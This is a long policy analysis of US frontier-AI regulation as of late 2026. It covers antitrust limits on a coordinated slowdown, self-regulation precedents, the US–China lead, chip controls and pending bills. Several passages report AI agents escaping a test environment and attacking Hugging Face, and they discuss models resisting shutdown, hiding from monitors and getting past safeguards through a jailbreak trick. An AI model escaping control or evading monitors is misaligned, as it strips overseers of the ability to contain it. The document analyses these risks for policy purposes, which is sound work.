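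The guidance would probably take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit may fail, since executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development at all.

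Only Congress could remove the risk of private suits completely. To allow a slowdown, an antitrust exemption would have to cover agreements about when companies train, use and release models, and protect the companies from federal, state and private lawsuits. Lawmakers could limit the danger of a cartel by excluding prices and customers from the talks, having an agency approve each agreement, and setting an expiry date. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, supervised by antitrust officials, and gives participants a defense in court. Nobody has tested whether the act could cover a delay in training AI.

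Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies during negotiations on the annual defense bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

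Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because either a law or an agreement could let a company leave a race. A stronger reason for concern is that companies might lose interest in a regulator if they received permission to coordinate first.

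The administration wants the companies to regulate themselves, but it will not protect them if they jointly agree to slow down. That leaves whatever each company is willing to do alone, along with common standards that do not restrict output.

A binding rule avoids the antitrust problem. If a statute makes every developer wait 60 days, the companies are following the law, not an agreement among themselves. The Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition. So the companies can lawfully join in asking Congress for a delay that might be illegal for them to arrange privately.

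### What happened in other industries

American nuclear operators have the best-known record of successful self-regulation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within months the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shows them to the heads of the other companies, so an executive with a poorly rated plant has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings.

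American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, because federal regulation also became stricter after the accident. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation of electricity markets and consolidation of ownership had improved operating performance by 10 percent. Inspection also has limits. Acid had been eating through the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for years before workers discovered the damage in 2002, and neither INPO nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had noticed.

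The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on government enforcement. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but the plant had not changed enough. In 1987, after operators were found asleep on duty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top two executives left.

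The chemical industry tried something similar with less success. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which the American trade association required its members to accept from 1988. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using federal data on toxic releases, and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. The program then had no outside certification and no explicit sanctions, so a heavily polluting company could join and benefit from the other members' reputation.

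In a more careful comparison published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the program. This shows that signing a voluntary code can be poor evidence of good conduct, though it doesn't prove that such codes always make companies worse.

Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better than Responsible Care because INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the program and punish operators. Following King and Lenox, they think such sanctions may be necessary for self-regulation to succeed.

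Aviation safety can fail even when the government has the final say. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own employees do some of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and expertise to do it all. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, and it updated its old 737 instead of designing a new airplane. The new 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

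A House committee found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency. Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf.

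The crashes also weaken the argument that private penalties are enough. Boeing lost more than $20 billion and much of its reputation, far more than it could have gained by hurrying. But a penalty deters only people who expect to incur it, and Boeing's managers evidently thought a disaster unlikely. AI executives could make the same mistake, and they have less experience to learn from.

Bank supervision is the nearest precedent for embedded evaluators, and its record is mixed. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of their supervisors' time than equally large banks that rank lower in other districts. In 2020 the economists reported that the more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and coped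 better with downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This suggests that close inspection need not cost a company much, which is encouraging for Amodei's plan.

Supervisors with inside access can still miss a problem or fail to act on it. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase when its traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from them. Supervisors had found many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, but the Federal Reserve did not force the bank to fix them in time, and 31 supervisory findings were unresolved when it collapsed in 2023.

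### Which conditions hold for AI

Nuclear operators had several advantages that chemical companies lacked, and AI developers share only some of them:

| Condition | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | To some extent | To some extent |
| A careless company can take a careful one's customers | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
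| Knowledgeable outsiders inspect every company | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Someone can impose a serious penalty | Federal regulator and insurer | Regulators enforced pollution law, but nobody enforced the code | The European Commission, but no American federal agency |

The second condition may be the most important, and people who cite INPO often overlook it. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies whose rates the states controlled. A company that skimped on safety could not win customers from a more careful one in another state. In the game's terms, a company gained little by racing alone, so the operators never faced much of a dilemma. Frontier developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers, who can switch quickly.

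Nuclear operators also knew that another meltdown anywhere could close them all. The Price-Anderson Act strengthened this sense of shared risk by requiring every operator to help pay for a serious accident at any American reactor. An operator's share can now exceed $100 million for each reactor it owns. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, and would reduce the shortage of insurance that Anthropic described to investors.

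AI companies have some sense that an accident at one of them affects the others. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and the European Commission sent questions to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But an accident at one developer can also send customers to its competitors. Open-model developers and foreign companies may not join any American group.

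Inspection is the condition the companies are closest to meeting, through Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the auditors promised under the White House accord. But each signatory of the accord chooses its own auditor, whereas INPO judges every plant by the same standards and shows each company how it compares with the others. AI is also harder to inspect, because a new model can behave in ways nobody has seen before, while reactors of the same design change little from year to year.

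The companies could fix some of this without Congress. They could share one group of evaluators, compare results, and set up an insurance pool that charges careless members more. They would find it much harder to create a power to halt operations like the one that closed Peach Bottom. A developer could sign a contract that let an outsider halt its training runs, and would probably face no antitrust problem if it did so alone. But unless its rivals did the same, it would risk the worst outcome in the game, slowing down while a rival races.

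## Whether binding rules would cost the United States its lead over China

An American law could slow every American developer at once, but it could not bind Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Z.AI, which train some of China's strongest models. Johnson and Cruz both cited China in September. The argument behind their remarks is that rules would slow American companies, Chinese companies would not slow down, the United States would therefore lose its lead, and a world led by Chinese AI would be more dangerous. The argument fails if any of these claims is false, and whether the first is true depends heavily on the rule. Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, which most of the bills in Congress do not contain.

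### How long the lead is

One way to measure the lead is to count the months before a Chinese model matches the best American one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the gap averaged 7 months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government center that tests AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 about 8 months behind the leading American models.

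On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), overstated this result, because Arena mostly measures which answers users prefer. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at hacking, though this estimate, by CAISI, rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of China's best models are open, so this is also a rough guide to the national gap.

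The lead looks much smaller when measured in percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed," because Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. But the percentage varies with the test, and SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) got results from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the method. Months are a more useful measure here, because the delay caused by rules would also be measured in time.

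A reasonable estimate of the U.S. lead in 2026 is therefore four to eight months. Each month of lead may now represent a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been growing by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close. But it also found that since January 2026 open models had trailed by 8 points but only four months, which suggests that the frontier has been moving faster.

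All of these figures leave out unreleased models. CAISI could give a better answer by running the same private tests on the newest models from both countries, including American models still in development.

### The cost of a check and the cost of a slowdown

The Democratic bill that Cruz blocked would have given officials access to a new model at least 45 days before its release. If this review delayed every American release by the full 45 days, each model would come out 45 days later, but the delay would not accumulate, because a developer could train its next model while officials examined the finished one.

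A pause or a permanent reduction in speed works differently. The table shows what would happen to a lead of seven months, and to one of four, if Chinese developers kept their present pace:

| American policy | Seven-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 45-day review of every model | Falls to 5.5 months and stays there | Falls to 2.5 months and stays there |
| Six-month pause in development | Falls to 1 month | China leads by 2 months |
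| Progress at half speed | Gone after 14 months | Gone after 8 months |
| Indefinite moratorium | Gone after 7 months | Gone after 4 months |

Johnson is right about a moratorium if China's pace does not depend on what American companies do, but his argument is much weaker against a review.

The 45 days are also probably an overestimate. Trump's voluntary review already allows up to 30 days, so the bill would add about 15 for a company that uses the whole period. Companies also test their models before release, and some of that testing could run alongside the government's. The time they allow for it varies widely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models.

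For comparison, Epoch's index had four successive record-holders between September 2024 and April 2025, at intervals of 96, 104 and 16 days. A 45-day delay would have been long enough for a company to lose the record in one of those three cases. That would be a commercial loss for the company, but not a loss for the United States if the company that overtook it was also American.

Reliable estimates of the monetary cost are scarcer. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system for a high-risk AI product would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, but such products are much simpler to assess than a frontier model. Even if a testing program cost Anthropic $100 million a year, that would equal only about 13 hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Delay is therefore likely to matter more to a large developer than the cost of testing.

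Amodei's proposed speed limit differs from an audit because it slows development by design. If a new generation of models would otherwise take 90 days, a 90-day wait could halve the pace, though the slowdown would be smaller if research with the previous model went well. Amodei cannot fairly say this rule has no drawbacks, but the slowdown is not a fair argument for his opponents to use against audits.

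Accidents also delay development. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, though no law required the pause. A rule that prevented one such accident could save more time than a 45-day review would take.

The companies that have used the federal review could settle much of this by publishing the dates when each model was ready, when the tests ended and when it went on sale. Outsiders could then see how many days the review had added.

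### What China requires of its own developers

China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules took effect in August 2023. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company should test its model with at least 2,000 questions, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought not to answer. Much of this concerns politically sensitive content, and the rules exempt research not offered to the public.

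Like Washington, China has mostly relied on voluntary measures to address catastrophic risk. A government framework published in September 2025 warned about loss of control and AI assistance with weapons, but it was not binding. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 alongside the American companies.

So China does regulate its AI developers, but it mainly checks for different dangers. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that getting approval had taken months. Chinese models still stayed within several months of the American frontier. That is some evidence that a country can review models before release without falling far behind, although tests for dangerous capabilities might take longer than tests for forbidden opinions.

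None of this shows that China would slow its training if the United States did, but it might have less reason to hurry than American politicians assume. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and were not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. But Chinese companies may have bigger ambitions than their government, and Chan added that the military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack as well as defense.

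A change in the size of Chinese training runs would be better evidence than any policy statement. If American developers slowed for six months while the largest Chinese runs kept growing, the pessimists would be right.

### Rules at home and chip controls abroad

The developers who want binding rules do not propose to give up the lead. Amodei wrote in November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while it keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips. In effect, export controls would lengthen the lead, and American companies could spend some of the extra time on safety. (Anthropic would also sell more if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.)

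China is most vulnerable in computing power. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 percent. Chinese companies made up some of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's export bureau said it wanted to end this practice when it announced a new rule in November (BIS 2026).

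The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data center will provide companies based in China with computing power above a set threshold. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Linked data centers count together, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting work among them. Companies already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a license, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers.

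Early signs suggest this could matter more than a safety review. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A six-month delay would be four times as long as a 45-day review. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could push it into 2027.

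GLM-5.5 was already late because OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. A company that copies American models cannot start until it has access to them, so a later American release may also delay its Chinese imitators. This casts doubt on the table's assumption about China's pace. The more Chinese progress depends on copying, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

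Evasion is a serious weakness in the developers' plan. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model through a system that changed how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The new rule covers rented chips, but it depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese parent company might still gain access to them.

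Theft could defeat both halves of the plan. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the trained model without needing the chips to train it. When Wang and colleagues scored companies, most could show little about how they protected their weights, so a binding security standard is one rule that might help the United States keep its lead.

Chip controls may also encourage China to make its own chips, as Chinese commentators expect, according to Asia Times. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying China was "probably many years behind" on chips. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip the United States will license for sale to them. If the administration allows H200 sales to China while warning that safety rules would help China,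 it has to explain why the sales are less dangerous than the rules. It could argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but the small number of orders weakens that argument.

The release dates of the next Chinese flagship models should show whether the controls work. If Moonshot and Z.AI keep to their usual schedules after February and the quality of their models doesn't fall, either chips are getting past the controls or Chinese developers need fewer chips than US officials think.

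### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two measures as the White House. In November, Bessent said the talks would also cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

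A channel like this could help if a swarm of agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because a prompt warning might keep an accident from looking like an act of war. But neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed there that a human should be involved in any major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

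These arrangements may not last. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A statement that Biden and Xi made later that year, on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, lasted longer.

The two governments have announced nothing that limits how fast either country develops AI. Such a limit would be much harder to verify than a warning system. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, which both countries would regard as a security risk. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent, since it had no inspections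 and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after signing it.

The two governments could start smaller, for example by letting each other's experts confirm how much computing power a declared data center used for training. If they could not verify this at one site, an agreement to slow down everywhere would depend on trust.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous

An American lead does not remove all the danger from Chinese models, because a model that is seven months behind can still help a criminal. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing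 hacking ability of open models. Bessent argues that staying ahead gives defenders better tools against such attacks.

Political power is a better reason to fear a Chinese lead. A government that censors its citizens and threatens Taiwan could use the world's best AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and military planning. How serious this concern is depends partly on how much advantage a lead of a few months would bring. A short lead could become decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly, but if progress stays gradual, the country in second place can soon copy the leader.

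Loss of control is different, because a company's nationality matters less than how careful it is. The best-documented escapes of 2026 happened at American companies, though perhaps only because those companies disclose more. If the United States stayed ahead by skipping precautions that would have prevented an accident, its lead would not protect Americans or anyone else from it. Comparable incident records from Chinese developers, and the same loss-of-control tests on both countries' best models, would show whether American companies are more careful.

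## The bills before Congress and why none has passed

The main bills on frontier AI would make companies test their models, report accidents or admit inspectors. Some would also let a federal official stop a dangerous model, but none would impose a moratorium. Their sponsors disagree about how dangerous a model should be before an official can stop it, and about what should happen to the state laws already in force.

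### What the bills would do

The most detailed proposal with a published text is July's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that three Republicans and three Democrats released in June (Roll Call, 2026). The draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill keeps only the rules on frontier models.

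Those rules become stricter as a company grows. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a federally licensed private body, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

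The stricter duties would apply only to companies with enough revenue as well as enough spending, so a research company with nothing to sell would avoid most of the requirements however much it spent. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects $100 billion in benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would fail only if the chance of disaster reached 10 percent. Many people would refuse even the 1 percent risk, and an optimistic forecast of benefits could justify a much larger risk.

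Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the government to have access to each model before its public release. His bill with Brian Schatz is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, Roll Call reported. Companies would have to give the board access to a new model 45 days before release. An earlier Warner bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require companies to send the model and its weights to the National Security Agency, but only 21 days before release.

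The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing program for AI models. A company could not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it took part, and it would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part could release its model whatever the tests found. The program is mainly meant to give Congress evidence for a permanent system, and would end after seven years.

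The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after an incident.

Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had not released the text of a bill by mid-September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was meeting this duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws.

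The draft that Anthropic circulated resembles the FRONTIER Act but gives a federal judge the power to halt a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, which could ask the judge to halt a model that the evaluators found dangerous. Politico published the draft's terms in October, and Bot Mutiny summarized them.

The table's Warner–Schatz column is based on Roll Call's account, and its Anthropic column is based on Bot Mutiny's. Dashes mark terms that those accounts omit or that the Senate negotiators had not publicly settled.

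| | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Warner–Schatz | Hawley–Blumenthal | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies covered** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Frontier developers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Companies earning $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing | AI developers | Frontier developers |
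| **Duties before release** | Publish a report on the model; larger companies also follow a framework | Give the board 45 days' access and have a safety plan | Join federal testing | Be able to shut the system down | Take reasonable precautions | Publish a report and have a framework |
| **Who tests or assesses** | The company, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | AI Safety Board | Energy Department | Nobody | — | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |
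| **Who can block a model, and when** | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | — | Nobody, if the company cooperates | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | Federal government, if the model is unsafe | Federal judge, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat | None | 15 days | — | Reports required; evaluators have 72 hours to report imminent risks |
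| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an order | — | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | — | — |
| **Effect on state law** | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | — | No clause | No clause | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some rules on the same three subjects |

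The ordinary fines are small for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $183 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take about 0.5 percent of its revenue. The Kill Switch Act's top fine would take 11 percent. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who willfully violates an emergency order could also face up to 10 years in prison, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

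### One dangerous test result, day by day

Suppose that each bill is in force with its offices running, and that one of the largest developers finishes testing a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 60. Inside a sealed test network, the model broke into simulated power stations without human help. Staff think a real attack of this kind could cause $2 billion in damage. The model never left the test network, and nobody was hurt.

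Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to report the result within 72 hours, because an alarming test score is not a critical safety incident. That term means theft of or tampering with the model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by the model. The company would have to cover the danger in its next summary of risks from internal use, which could be three months away.

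The verifier could act sooner because it has continuing access to the company's records. Suppose it reads the results and decides on day 10 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must tell the commerce secretary by day 13. If the secretary issues a provisional order on day 14, the company must stop whatever the order covers. The company has until day 24 to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, which means by day 54 at the latest. The provisional order expires on day 59. To keep blocking the model, the secretary must replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. If the secretary does nothing, the company can release the model on day 60 or earlier, provided it publishes its risk assessment.

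Warner and Schatz's board would get access by day 15 even if no one at the company was worried. If the result counted as a safety incident, the company would also have to report it by day 30, or by day 3 if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department could ask for the model's weights on day 1, repeat the test and write a report. The company could still release the model on day 60, because its only duty is to cooperate.

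The Kill Switch Act would require nothing new before release, because it excludes whatever happens during structured testing. Suppose the AI company releases the model, and on day 70 the model attacks a real power company unprompted, causing $150 million in damage. The AI company would have until day 85 to report the attack. The secretary could order a shutdown as soon as officials established what had happened, and the order would stay in force during an appeal.

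Under the duty of care discussed by Senate negotiators, the commerce secretary could ask the company at any time what precautions it was taking. But the secretary would need some reason to ask, and no reported proposal from the talks would have required the company to disclose the result unasked.

Under Anthropic's draft, the time the Commerce Department has to act depends on when the evaluators next examine the model. If they complete an assessment on day 20 and find an imminent risk, the department will know by day 23 and have 37 days to persuade a judge before the planned release.

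Under the White House accord alone, the company's internal team should fix the problem "promptly," and its outside assessor and board committee should check the controls. The company could offer the model for voluntary federal review on day 30, or skip the review and release the model on day 60. No federal official could use the accord to stop the release. State law would still require a published report.

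The example shows how important it is to require companies to give officials the model. The FRONTIER Act has the strongest blocking power of the published bills, but that power is useless if the verifier misses the danger or the secretary ignores the warning. Warner and Schatz's board would see every model for 45 days, but it might still not understand them.

### How certain and how soon

A government may act too late if it waits for proof that a model is dangerous, but acting on suspicion may block many harmless models. If delaying a model's release costs $2 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 2 percent. A judge who asks whether the disaster is more likely than not would require a chance above 50 percent.

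Requiring the danger to be imminent suits a hosted service, which the company can switch off later, better than an open model. A model might take a year to cause a catastrophe, because criminals need time to learn what it can do. If the company publishes the model's weights, the last chance to prevent that catastrophe is the day of release, when it may still be far off.

The FRONTIER Act's test for an "imminent catastrophic risk" may be looser than it sounds. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. The government could argue that the risk is present as soon as a model is able to cause such harm and its safeguards are weak, even if nobody expects an attack for months. A company would answer that "imminent" must mean more than that, or Congress would not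 have added the word. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the website LessWrong, points out another mismatch in the FRONTIER Act, under which officials would hear about many small failures but could act only on very large dangers. Three of the act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report its attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. But to stop the tests, the secretary would have needed to argue that agents that had done little damage so far might soon do a great deal.

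The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and it requires no harm if a model resists shutdown or hides from its monitors. But the event must already have happened, and it must have occurred outside structured testing. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test, but the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

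Companies have good reason to want limits on official discretion. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration, which opposes binding rules, imposed export controls on Anthropic that shut down two of its most advanced models. It had no published standard for doing so. Politico reported that officials and executives settled the matter in "a whirlwind series of phone calls," according to Bot Mutiny. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that model reviews were unpredictable and opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

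The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act explicitly applies this limit to the president. But a president could cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and argue that the limit did not apply.

The two proposals protect companies in different ways. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model before defending the decision, and while the order is provisional, courts can review it only on constitutional claims. Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge before stopping a model. Cruz also prefers judges to agencies, which puts him closer to Anthropic's draft than to the bipartisan House bill on this point. Requiring a judge's approval first is a sensible safeguard if the danger develops over weeks, but it could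 be too slow if agents have already escaped control.

### Preemption

Supporters of preemption say that a developer cannot train a separate model for each state and should not have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. Cruz complained on 29 September about a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. So far, the three state laws on catastrophic risk require much the same things. The case for preemption would be stronger if states began to set conflicting technical standards or to block models themselves.

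Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with only a promise of federal regulation. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper reported. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

The July bill is narrower. It would override only state rules on three subjects, which are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws on fraud or negligence. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, and so could its protections for whistleblowers, which are not among the three subjects.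 However, the three-year limit has gone. (Roll Call still described the preemption as lasting three years in September, but the July text has no end date.)

As written, the FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with stronger ones. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and it provides for licensed verifiers and emergency orders, which no state law does. The main danger is in enforcement. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, but their case would stop if the US attorney general later sued over the same violations. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on.

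The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have a year to adopt their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits, so California could lose its power to enforce its own framework requirement months before the federal one began. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply. It could also follow Amodei's suggestion and make most of the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, but Republicans would then lose the single national standard they want in return for their votes.

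The bill's wording may also lead to lawsuits. The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, although the sponsors clearly meant to cover them.

### Whether the government could judge a model

The United States has some people who can test frontier models, but probably too few for the work these bills would create. If six companies each released a model every two months and the government examined each for 45 days, it would have four or five models under review at any time. Each review would need specialists in hacking, biology and the behavior of AI agents, whom the companies also want to hire.

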